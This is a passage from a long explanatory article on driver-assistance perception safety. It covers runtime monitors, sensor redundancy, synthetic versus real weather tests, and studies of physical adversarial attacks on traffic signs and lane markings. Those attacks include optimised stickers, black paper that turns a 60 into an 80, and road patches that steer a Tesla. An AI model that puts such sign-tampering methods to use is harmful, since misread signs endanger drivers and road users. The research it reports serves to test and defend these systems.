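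Testing a car on unfamiliar signs and routes works well against memorised answers. A car that reads three unfamiliar signs has shown that it can read signs of that kind in those conditions. Such testing does less to stop manufacturers neglecting whatever the test omits. Manufacturers can see that the EU test excludes fog, blinding sun and damaged signs, whichever signs and routes are chosen within the rules. A manufacturer that spends money on reading a faded sign in low sun gains nothing in the approval test, so it needs another reason to do that work.

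## The case for assuming the camera will fail and limiting the harm

A car that passes the EU speed-assistance test will still encounter the fog, blinding sun and faded signs that the test leaves out. Many safety engineers conclude that no amount of testing will make a camera and its detector reliable enough on their own. They assume the camera will sometimes be wrong, and add parts to the car that detect its errors or limit the harm they cause.

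Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, argued that since nobody can guarantee a detector free of mistakes, the car needs a separate mechanism to catch them. Engineers have four main ways to do this:

- Plausibility checks compare the detector's output with simple facts about roads and moving objects.
- Uncertainty estimates state how far the output may be from the truth.
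- Runtime monitors watch the perception pipeline while the car drives and signal when its output should not be trusted.
- A second type of sensor, such as radar, measures the same scene in a different way.

The car also needs a safe response to an alarm. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) can show "limit unknown", and cruise control can leave a larger gap to the car ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has no easy option, because switching it off in fog removes protection when the driver most needs it.

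### How much a monitor can add

Suppose a detector misses 1 in 1,000 objects and a monitor catches 90% of the misses. Out of a million objects, the detector misses 1,000 and the monitor catches 900, which leaves 100 missed by both, or 1 in 10,000. Cutting the detector's own miss rate tenfold would usually be much harder.

This result depends on the monitor working equally well wherever the detector fails. Suppose 10,000 of the million objects appear in fog, and half of the detector's 1,000 misses happen there. In clear air, the monitor catches 90% of the 500 misses and leaves 50. In fog, it works from the same grey picture as the detector, so it catches only 20% and leaves 400. The car now misses 450 objects in total, or about 1 in 2,200. In fog it misses 1 in 25, which is hardly better than the 1 in 20 it would miss without a monitor.

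Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one circumstance disables both a component and its backup. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) shows how quickly it erodes the benefit of a second detector. If each of two detectors misses a share *p* of objects, the share that both miss is

*p² + ρp(1 − p)*

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the detectors fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same objects. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the formula gives:

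| Correlation | Share of objects that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second detector only halves the number of misses. The researchers struggled to get below 0.5 with networks that used data from the same sensor, even when the networks had different designs and were trained on separate images. Their experiments used small images of handwritten characters, so the figure may differ for road scenes. They also calculated that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

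### Plausibility checks

Suppose a classifier reports a limit of 15 km/h on a motorway. The software rejects the reading because 15 is not among the country's motorway limits. This check takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it catches only impossible values. If the classifier reads a 60 as an 80 on a road where both are legal, the check accepts the error.

Other checks use the laws of motion. If the detector places a car 40 metres ahead in one frame and 15 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, the gap would have closed at 900 km/h, so at least one of the positions is wrong.

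The software can also require an object to appear in several consecutive frames before the car brakes. If false boxes appeared at random in 1% of frames, the chance of one appearing in each of three consecutive frames would be about one in a million. But the shadow of an overpass stays in view, and the network may mistake it for an object in every frame. Waiting for more frames also delays braking.

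A tracker can also hide misses by remembering objects. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025), the tracker keeps a stopped car on its list until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five more misses then lead to a collision. The tracker can therefore make up for a short run of misses but not a long one, such as one caused by a bank of fog.

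A stricter check compares two sensors. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception in Automated Driving Systems*, tried one on a model car an eighth of full size. The car had a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. It calculates a safety zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and other data.
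2. It discards objects outside the zone and readings that are too old.
3. It compares the class, distance, width and height of the objects that each sensor's software reports.
4. It signals "inconsistent" if an object on one list has no close match on the other.

The researchers tested the monitor in three scenes with a stationary car. The monitor signalled an inconsistency when only the lidar detected a wooden dummy inside the zone. It signalled none when the dummy stood outside the zone, or when both sensors detected a traffic light. All three results were correct, but three scenes are too few to estimate the rate of misses or false alarms.

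If both sensors miss a pedestrian, both lists are empty and the monitor reports that they are consistent. The scenes did not test this gap in the design. The two lists were also not fully independent, because both came from the same type of detector and the distances came from the lidar.

### Uncertainty estimates and calibration

Nothing in a detector's network guarantees that its confidence score matches the probability that a detection is correct. Engineers call a detector calibrated if the two match, so that about 900 of 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct. If only 700 are correct, the detector is overconfident, and a function that brakes at 0.9 will brake wrongly three times as often as its designers expect.

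A common correction divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the raw score is 4 for "60" and 2 for "80", with no other candidates. The network would normally convert these into 88% confidence in "60". Dividing both scores by 2 first lowers it to 73%. Engineers choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on a set of test pictures. If those pictures show clear weather, the corrected confidence can still be badly wrong in fog.

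Calibration cannot help when the detector misses an object completely, because that object has no box and therefore no score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether low confidence could still warn of missed objects in a lidar detector. They took the highest score in each frame and treated a low value as a warning. Given a random frame with a miss and a random frame without one, this method would correctly identify the frame with the miss only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers suggest that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one object usually gets a high score.

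Engineers can also estimate uncertainty by comparing several answers for the same image. A Bayesian neural network has a range of possible values for each weight instead of a single value. The software draws a set of weights at random, calculates an answer, and repeats this many times. The more the answers vary, the higher the estimated uncertainty.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used this method to keep a simulated car safe without changing its detectors. The car follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. The researchers drove it in 20 kinds of weather and recorded 5,000 pairs of true and estimated positions. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian network to predict which true positions could have produced a given estimate. For example, if the perception software estimates that the car ahead is 30 metres away, the network might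 return distances from 22 to 33 metres. The controller then acts as if the distance is 22 metres, the most dangerous in that range.

The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect information about positions, the car was safe in all of them. With the detectors alone, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, and it hit the car ahead or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and left 12 unsafe. In those 33, the car took only 2.8% longer on average than it did with perfect information, so the correction did not work simply by making the car drive very slowly.

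The correction's success depended heavily on the steering method. Nine of the 12 remaining failures happened with one method, while the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with another. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a correction tested with one steering method will work with a different one.

Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if its true position always lies within the estimated range and their other assumptions hold. In tests on new data, the true position was within the range 91.2% of the time. At ten estimates a second, it would fall outside the range almost once a second on average. The researchers trace the 12 failures to these misses and acknowledge that any method that learns the range from data has this problem. The simulated car also had a depth camera, which is different from an ordinary driver-assistance camera.

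### Monitors that detect bad pictures and missed objects

Some runtime monitors check inside the network for signs of an object it missed, and others check whether the whole image is unfamiliar or too poor to use.

Rahman and colleagues built an early alarm for missed traffic signs. Their detector discards any sign with a score below 0.5, but they noticed that its inner layers often still respond strongly where a discarded sign stands. The alarm finds these places, collects 4,640 values from the inner layers for each one, and passes them to a small second network, which classifies the response as a missed sign or something else, such as a shop front.

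On Belgian road pictures in normal weather, the researchers set the alarm to catch 80% of the signs the detector missed. About 90% of the alarms were then correct, or roughly nine false alarms for every 80 missed signs caught. In fog added by software, 76.5% were correct, or about 25 false alarms for every 80 missed signs caught.

The detector itself deteriorated much more, missing 25% of signs in normal weather and 60% in fog. Out of 100 signs, an alarm that catches 80% of misses would leave five misses unflagged in normal weather and 12 in fog. The true figures are probably worse, because the 80% seems to count only missed signs that left a trace in the detector's inner layers. The 80% figure also assumes that somebody adjusts the alarm for each kind of weather, and an alarm with one fixed setting might catch fewer.

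*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a newer monitor that is meant to detect when a detector has missed people. The detector runs alongside DINO, a general-purpose image network that learned from pictures without labels. The monitor turns each network's internal values into a list of 64 numbers, treats each list as a direction, and measures the angle between the two. It was trained to make the angle small when the detector found everybody in a picture and large when the detector missed somebody. If the angle is too large, the monitor rejects the picture.

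The researchers tested the monitor on 2,693 everyday photographs and set it to reject 5% of the pictures on which the detector had made no mistake. The detector found 64.3% of the people without the monitor, and 84.5% in the pictures that the monitor accepted. The monitor was therefore useful, but the detector still missed about one person in six in the accepted pictures.

In rain, snow and fog, the gain was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor removed only about 16% of the misses, compared with 57% on ordinary photographs, and bad weather is when a car most needs the alarm. Zimmermann and colleagues present the bad-weather result as a good one, and the monitor did beat its competitors.

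The same tests included three monitors that only check whether a picture is unfamiliar. On ordinary photographs, they raised the share of people found from 64.3% to at most 65.5%. Unfamiliarity is a poor guide to whether a detector has failed, because detectors often miss people in familiar scenes, for example when a person is small or partly hidden, and may work well in strange ones.

Yatbaz and colleagues extended their lidar monitor to summarise the detector's internal values over several frames, because an object may disappear gradually behind another. This only slightly improved the monitor's ranking of good and bad frames. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it had to flag 76% of the good frames as well. In their test set of 6,019 frames, that means about 3,900 false alarms and 870 correct ones. When set to catch half of the bad frames, it still flags 24% of the good ones.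 The researchers describe the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

Salvi and colleagues tried to avoid false alarms with rules that people can read. Their monitor ignores the objects in the picture and uses the weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. From 6,127 pictures it learned ten groups of conditions, each with a typical example. A new picture belongs to a group to the degree

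*μ = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²)*

where *d* is the distance between the new conditions and the typical example, and *σ* is the spread of the group. A picture at distance *σ* belongs to the group with a degree of 0.5, and one at three times that distance with a degree of 0.1. The rules are "fuzzy" because a picture can belong partly to several groups. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the detector will work.

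An engineer can check these rules. For instance, they classed a snowy city street in daytime as reliable and certain overcast city streets as unreliable. The monitor raised false alarms on only 3% of the pictures, but it caught none of the cases in which the detector missed a car directly ahead. It left more danger than any of the four alternatives, including an alarm that went off at random. These results for dangerous misses do not support the abstract's claim that the monitor improves safety more than other monitors do, with an acceptable loss of availability.

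The researchers reply that they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, so a monitor had little left to improve. Yet a neural network in the same test caught about 85% of the dangerous misses. It did so by raising false alarms on 77% of the pictures. An alarm that went off at random equally often would have caught about 77% of the misses. These percentages are imprecise because the test contained only about a dozen dangerous misses.

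### A second type of sensor

A monitor that uses the camera's picture cannot recover information missing from it. Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through fog, and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of sensors and detection methods, rates radar "Very Good" in bad weather and both cameras and lidar "Poor".

Radar cannot replace the camera for every function. The same survey rates radar as poor at telling types of object apart, and radar cannot read the digits on a sign or follow a painted line. ISA therefore needs a map as its second source, which helps against glare only if it is up to date.

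If an AEB system uses both a camera and a radar, its designers must choose whether the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle or only when both do. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of obstacles, independently of the other. If either can trigger braking, the car misses only 1 in 10,000 obstacles, but it brakes for the false alarms of both sensors. If both must agree, false alarms become rare, but the car misses about 2% of obstacles, twice as many as with one sensor.

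With three sensors, a majority vote can reduce both missed obstacles and false alarms. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a simplified version of the design in BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a level 3 system. Radar, camera and lidar each have their own software, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three request it. If each missed 1% of obstacles, independently of the others, at least two would miss the same obstacle about once in 3,400 cases. The developers train the three networks on separate data to make shared mistakes less likely.

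The sensors' failures are also not fully independent. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. If both miss a stopped car, the only braking request comes from the camera, and the vote does not trigger the brakes. The developers therefore estimate how well each sensor performs on stationary objects in particular, instead of multiplying average error rates.

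Two sensors can share a cause of failure and still fail differently. According to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), bad weather affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera may miss an object while a lidar detects one that isn't there because of reflections from particles in the air. Radar has other weaknesses, such as interference from irrelevant metal objects. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) adds that sensors with overlapping views are not independent if one program merges all their data. It proposes one complete channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar.

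Even separate sensors depend on shared software and correct alignment. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a frozen or delayed frame can corrupt the data before the car combines the sensors' readings. If a sensor's recorded position is slightly wrong, the objects it detects appear in the wrong place even though every sensor seems to be working. Radar protects the car when the sun blinds the camera, but it doesn't protect against these faults.

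### The dispute over camera-only systems

In 2021 Tesla began delivering its Model 3 and Model Y in North America without radar, relying on cameras alone. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that when radar and camera disagree, the car has to rely on one of them, and that the camera is much more precise. Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, said that radar sometimes lost track of a car that braked hard or registered a bridge as an obstacle. He argued that the company would progress faster if its engineers concentrated on one type of sensor. Supporters of the camera-only approach add that people drive by sight.

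Tesla is right that disagreement between sensors is a problem, because designers must choose whether the car reacts when either sensor detects something or only when both do. However, removing the radar ends the disagreement without fixing the camera's errors. In fog, a contradiction between the sensors may be the only sign that the camera has missed something. The comparison with human eyes proves little, because people also have trouble seeing in fog and glare.

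Recent experiments support using a second sensor in poor visibility. In *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026), researchers connected either a camera or a radar to a model that describes road scenes, and scored each version with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The camera version scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, while the radar versions stayed above 0.44 in all weather. The training data contained no fog or light snow, so a camera system trained on those conditions would probably do better.

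*RADE-Net* (2026) presents a radar-only detector that beat lidar and camera-lidar systems in almost every kind of bad weather but lost to them in normal weather. The radar systems scored higher in bad weather than in good, which the paper attributes to differences in how many objects the test data contain and how far away they are. The scores can therefore be used to compare sensors in the same kind of weather, but they don't show how much the weather itself affects detection.

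Combining sensors does not always help. *RAF* (2026) found that adding lidar to one camera-radar system raised its average precision from 41.5 to 66.4, and reports that lidar remains valuable even in bad weather. This qualifies the survey's rating of lidar as "Poor", since a sensor that performs badly alone can still add information. But adding a camera to systems that already had lidar and radar gave mixed results in bad weather. In one version, the score for locating objects in three dimensions fell in five of seven weather conditions.

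Musk was therefore right that a poor sensor can make a combination of sensors worse, but in these tests the poor sensor was the camera. The researchers reduced the problem by giving each sensor less weight when its data looked unreliable, instead of removing it.

These results weaken the general claim that cameras make radar unnecessary, but they do not settle whether Tesla was wrong to drop radar in 2021. The three experiments used 4D radar, which also measures height and so can help distinguish a bridge from a stopped car. Tesla's older radar was much worse at this. The experiments also tested research models, not production cars, and a detector's score does not show how often a car would brake wrongly. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust covers whether the system detects poor visibility and responds properly.

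Whichever sensors a manufacturer chooses, it has to measure how well the backup works when the camera fails. In the fog example, the result depended mostly on whether the monitor caught 90% or 20% of the misses. Tests in real fog are hard to arrange. Rahman and colleagues used software to add fog to clear photographs, and Miao and colleagues used a simulator. A monitor that works in simulated fog protects drivers only if real fog affects the networks in much the same way.

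## Do artificial worst cases predict failures on real roads?

Engineers look for failures mostly in altered photographs and simulators rather than in the real weather and signs that drivers encounter, so the problem with artificial fog applies to other tests too.

Supporters of worst-case searches argue that an artificial image can expose a real weakness even if that exact image never appears on a road. For example, a network that misses a speed sign in simulated haze may depend too much on strong contrast, which real weather also reduces. Critics reply that many of these failures require patterns that never occur on a road, and that the software leaves out many real conditions, such as wet asphalt reflecting headlamps at dusk.

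Both sides can be right, because engineers use artificial images for three purposes:

- to find weaknesses that they can repair;
- to choose the best of several networks;
- to estimate how often a car will fail.

A test can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

### Fog, snow and night

Engineers use artificial weather because real bad weather is hard to collect. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) notes that collecting real fog takes a lot of time and money and depends on unpredictable weather. Foggy Driving, a collection of real foggy scenes, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). If a detector finds 70 of 100 objects in a set of that size, its true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

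Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of artificial and real weather in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took networks trained on ordinary street scenes and tested each one twice. The first test used clear pictures artificially altered in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at medium strength. The second used ACDC, a collection of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The networks did semantic segmentation, so the results may not carry over fully to detectors that draw boxes.

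The researchers then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the artificial ones, and 0 means there is no linear relation between them.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 changes | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
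| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Squaring the correlations shows that the artificial scores account for about 75% of the variation in real scores for snow, 12% for fog and 7% for night. A team choosing a network for foggy roads would therefore learn little from its score in this artificial fog.

The artificial snow looks quite different from real snow, yet it predicted the real scores best. Artificial frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals on the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. So how natural a picture looks to people is a poor guide to whether it makes a good test. This matters for methods that rely on human judgement, such as the naturalness ratings that Irshad and colleagues collected for their worn signs.

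The poor results for fog and night are partly due to crude software. The standard fog effect spreads haze over the picture without regard to distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects most. The standard brightness effect makes a picture lighter, so it imitates night poorly. Agnihotri and colleagues did not test artificial fog based on the Japanese manufacturers' association's formula. Even that formula usually assumes that fog is equally dense everywhere, but real fog often drifts across a road in banks.

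Agnihotri and colleagues also recorded each network's lowest score across the 15 changes. That score predicted performance in real bad weather slightly better than the average did, which supports reporting a worst case. They conclude that artificial changes are a reliable proxy when the aim is to compare networks. But part of the overall correlation may arise simply because a better network tends to score higher on any kind of picture.

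Artificial and real scores can also be far apart even when they are highly correlated. Suppose three networks score 40, 50 and 60 in artificial snow, and 20, 30 and 40 in real snow. The correlation is 1 and the artificial test ranks the networks correctly, but it overstates each network's real-snow score by 20 points.

Measuring how well a detector performs in real weather requires testing it there. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-day pictures and tested them on 3,134 pictures from ACDC. Performance fell by up to 63%, with the largest fall at night. DETR, the least robust of the five, kept on average 69% of its clear-weather score across the four conditions.

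Some of that loss may have causes other than weather. The clear pictures came from American roads and the others from Swiss ones, so the cameras, vehicles and streets also differed. The largest reported drop was for buses, but the test pictures contain only 23 buses in fog, so detecting one more or one fewer changes the share found by over four percentage points.

Across the two studies, darkness caused the largest loss in real pictures and was also the condition that the standard artificial changes predicted least accurately. There is even less evidence about low sun, because ACDC has no category for glare. Neither study shows whether simulated glare would predict how a network reads the 60 sign in the winter-sun example.

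### The argument over altered stop signs

The dispute about deliberately altered signs is older, and both sides had to change their claims. By 2017, researchers could fool a neural network with small changes to a digital picture, and some had shown that the changes still worked after the picture was printed and photographed. It was unclear whether they would work on a camera in a moving car.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that altered signs would not reliably fool a detector in a moving car. They expected a pattern to work only within a narrow range of distances and angles, and both change as the car moves. They printed clean and altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from half a metre and a metre and a half, to imitate a full-size sign several metres away. Their most effective pattern lowered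 the detection rate from 65% to 29% at the shorter distance, but only from 28% to 27% at the longer one.

They then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one run it mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but identified it correctly in all the others, so a majority vote over the frames would have given the right answer.

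At the longer distance, the detector found barely a quarter of the clean signs, so a pattern had few detections to prevent. Distance weakened fine patterns, but one coarser pattern, designed to fool a classifier, worked better from farther away. There, the detector found 7% of the altered signs and 30% of the clean ones.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes an attack designed to overcome the problem. The researchers searched for one pattern that worked across many photographs of the same sign, taken from different distances and angles. They restricted the changes to patches that looked like graffiti and to colours a printer could reproduce. They then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph from about 75 metres away, and checked every tenth frame. With a full poster over the sign, the network classified the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit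 in every frame they checked. With stickers, it did so in 84.8% of them, so a majority vote across the frames would have given the wrong answer in both tests.

However, the researchers cropped each frame to the sign before giving it to the network, a classifier. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors on the same pictures and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that a tight crop removes most of the effect of distance and angle, while a detector has to locate the sign and never places its box exactly. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, not that detectors were immune.

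About two months after that claim, in December 2017, three of the same four researchers published patterns that did fool both detectors, although they needed large changes to the sign (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then extended the earlier sticker attack to detectors. It also showed the reverse effect, with stickers on a cupboard or an office wall making a detector report a stop sign in 25% to 79% of frames.

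The sceptics had shown that particular patterns failed, but better searches soon found others that worked. They were still right that fooling a classifier, fooling a detector and fooling a car are different achievements. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system, and claims that it worked consistently in real driving conditions, though one success could not show how vulnerable other cars were.

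### Tests on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 and 2024 car models from popular brands in the United States. They recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from the camera. The manufacturers' networks are secret, so the researchers designed the attack patterns on two publicly available networks and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gives five combinations of car and sign. With three attacks and two networks, that made 30 tests, each run three times.

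Every car recognised every unaltered sign. The altered signs had no effect in 28 of the 30 tests. In the other two, which used stop signs and the same car, the car missed the sign every time. No attack hid a speed-limit sign. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when patterns made for one research network were tested on another.

The result supports the critics, since most of the artificial failures did not carry over to cars on sale. It also gives the supporters some evidence, because one popular car had a weakness that could be exploited every time and that its manufacturer had apparently not fixed. The researchers reported it to the company.

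An attack's success rate can also depend on the test conditions. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), by Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an attempt to repeat a published sticker attack. The original attack had a success rate of 77.5% over a set of simulated viewing conditions, and their version reached 75.4%. When they changed the set of conditions, the rate fell to 55%. In a further test, they turned the patch slightly, shifted its colour, and changed the brightness, colour strength and perspective of the picture. The success rate dropped from 70% to between 7% and 18%.

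The researchers also put printed patches on a real stop sign in a laboratory and found that a small camera movement could determine whether the attack worked. They conclude that an attack on a real road would take a lot of money and expertise, and note that an attacker might get a similar effect by altering the sign at random.

### Signs that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars they tested retain information from earlier images, unlike a single-image classifier, which processes each picture separately. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. These cars evidently store a sign's type and position until they have passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker drops a lost object within about three seconds.

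Hiding a sign is hard because the car stores it after one clear view, so the attack has to work during the whole approach. Getting the car to accept a false sign is easier, because the attacker has to fool it only once.

Suppose the approach consists of *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack works in each stretch with probability *f*. If the stretches are independent, then

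*chance of hiding a real sign = f^m*

*chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − f)^m*

With *f* at 50% and five stretches, the chance of hiding a sign is 3% and the chance of creating one is 97%. Averaging only over frames would give 50% for both. Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of this calculation to a published attack. The attack's success rate at hiding a stop sign from the network it was designed against fell from 57% to 7%. It nearly always worked beyond 20 metres but rarely between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would have registered the sign.

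The stretches are not independent. A sticker that fools the network at 20 metres will probably also fool it at 19, so the formula may understate how often a sign stays hidden.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the car's speed. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph and started about 50 metres from the sign, so the car had 22 seconds to see it. At 30 mph it would have had less than four. If an attack worked 90% of the time in each second, the formula gives a 10% chance of hiding the sign for 22 seconds and a 66% chance for four. The low success rate in the car park may therefore understate the risk at normal speed.

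Memory also does not fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks. The one car that did not store its sign in memory resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that the attacks fooled kept signs in memory for a long time. Wang and colleagues call memory one possible major factor, and differences between the cars' undisclosed networks may matter as much.

The same mechanism affects ordinary failures. In the winter-sun example, glare spoiled nine of 11 attempts to read the sign. A car that stores a sign after one brief clear view might still show the new limit, but a system that needs three matching readings would not. A one-second view was enough in the tests, but the researchers did not try shorter ones. A car that stores signs this readily may also store a mistake. If a shadow makes a 60 look like an 80 for a second, the limit the car then shows depends on whether a later reading replaces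 the first, which Wang and colleagues left for future work.

### Black paper and 17 cars

Attackers are rare, and most signs that confuse a camera are faded, dirty or vandalised. In *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (2021), Babić, Babić and colleagues tested simple changes of this kind on 17 cars from 14 brands. They put up four speed limit signs and three no-overtaking signs, all new, on a campus road in Zagreb. Each car drove past them at 40 to 60 km/h in sunny weather, once with the signs unaltered and once for each of eight alterations. A researcher in the car noted what the display showed.

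| Condition of the signs | Correct | Not recognised | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Red ring covered in black | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| Small change to the digits or symbols | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| Another small change to them | 4% | 82% | 14% |

When the researchers covered half of each sign or painted graffiti over the symbols, the cars failed to recognise 98% to 100% of them.

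The 5% error rate for unaltered signs is the most striking figure, because nothing was wrong with the signs, the weather or the view. It represents six wrong readings out of 119, all on the 90 and 100 km/h signs and all by four of the 17 cars. The 119 readings include overtaking signs, which some of the cars could not display. For speed limits alone, the cars were right 58 times out of 68, showed nothing four times and showed a wrong limit six times (9%).

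Neither percentage is a good estimate for real roads. Each car passed each unaltered sign only once, and a limit of 100 km/h is out of place on a campus. One car displayed a 90 sign as 30, which would be a more believable limit there. The setting may have caused mistakes if a car compared signs with a map or the type of road, but the researchers had no technical data to check this. Most of the cars dated from 2020, before the EU approval test applied. Babić and colleagues argue that real traffic would be harder, because they tested with new signs, dry roads and no other vehicles.

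A piece of black paper was enough to make the 6 on a 60 sign resemble an 8. No car then showed the correct limit. Nine showed a wrong one and eight showed none. The result shows that many brands shared this weakness, but it does not prove that cameras are worse than drivers, because people might misread the sign too.

The researchers chose these changes by considering which digits look alike, without a computer search. The changes disturbed far more cars than the calculated patterns in the American test. The two studies used different cars and counted different errors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a change to a digit's shape carries over from one network to another more easily than a pattern calculated on a particular network. For ordinary road safety, worn and altered digits are probably the better place to start looking for failures.

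### Worn, wet and temporary lane markings

The best-known artificial test for lane markings is also an attack. In 2019 Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, stuck three small patches on the road at a junction. A Tesla with steering assistance on treated them as a lane line and steered towards the oncoming lane. Hiding an existing line took much more conspicuous changes. Tesla replied that the test was unrealistic because a driver can take over at any time.

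As with signs, creating a false lane line was easier than hiding a real one. A lane-keeping system has to follow worn and broken lines, so it must accept weak evidence of a line. That also makes it more likely to follow a repaired crack, or an old line that shows through at roadworks. The patches were an artificial version of a problem that road crews create by accident. The test involved one car model and software that Tesla has since replaced, so it is weak evidence about cars on sale now.

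Rain has been easier to imitate on a whole car than in a photograph. In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) fitted cars with a device that sprayed water on the windscreen in front of the camera. The cars with lane keeping assistance left their lane in 69% of the test runs. Because the water was real, the result did not depend on how accurately a computer drew the drops. But the spray did not reproduce a wet road, and reflections from the surface are one of the main reasons cameras lose a painted line in rain. Like the Tencent test, the AAA test shows that a failure can happen, but not how often drivers encounter it.

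### Finding, ranking and estimating

The evidence best supports using artificial tests to find weaknesses. The strongest evidence is that Irshad and colleagues' retraining on artificial wear also helped with real damaged signs, which it probably would not have done if the artificial failures had nothing in common with real ones. A failure found on a computer still needs a physical test. Engineers can print the sign or spray the windscreen and then drive a car past, as the tests on commercial cars did. If the failure disappears, they have learned something about the rest of the system.

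Artificial tests need more care when they are used to rank networks. Tests with artificial snow ranked segmentation networks fairly well, but tests with the standard artificial fog and brightness changes did not. A team can check its own method by running its candidate networks on a few hundred real pictures of the same condition. If the networks rank differently on the real pictures, the team should not use the artificial scores to choose which one goes into the car.

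The evidence is against using artificial tests to estimate failure rates, because they can overstate or understate the danger. A search overstates it by picking the worst version of each picture, which is why Irshad and colleagues' search misled networks far more often than real damage did. A fixed set of artificial conditions can understate it by omitting whatever its designers did not think of. For example, four of the 17 cars in Zagreb misread new signs in sunshine, which no list of worst cases would include.

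An estimate of failures on real roads also depends on how often the condition occurs. Suppose a network misreads 30% of signs in artificial fog, and the manufacturer assumes that one sign in 200 stands in fog that thick. The manufacturer would then expect the network to misread 0.15% of all signs because of fog. If real fog causes errors on 60% of signs and one sign in 100 stands in it, the rate is 0.6%, four times as high. The manufacturer can learn the error rate in real fog and how often signs stand in it only from real roads.

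## What should be counted: frames, kilometres, events or collisions?

A failure rate depends on what the failures are divided by, and that choice can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a car drives 400 km and the speed limit changes 100 times. At 25 of those changes its intelligent speed assistance (ISA) shows the wrong limit, and each error lasts 1 km. The system is right for 375 km, or 93.75% of the distance, which is above the 90% that the EU approval test requires, but it is right at only 75% of the changes.

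The two scores would agree only if each error lasted as long as the average stretch between changes, which is 4 km here. A car that corrects its errors sooner scores better by distance than by event.

### Thatcham Research's drives on British roads

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation that also rates cars for insurers, published a comparison of the two scores in June 2026. Its engineers spent more than three weeks driving an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y over about 4,500 miles (7,200 km), according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. They gave each car two seconds to show a new limit, as the EU test does.

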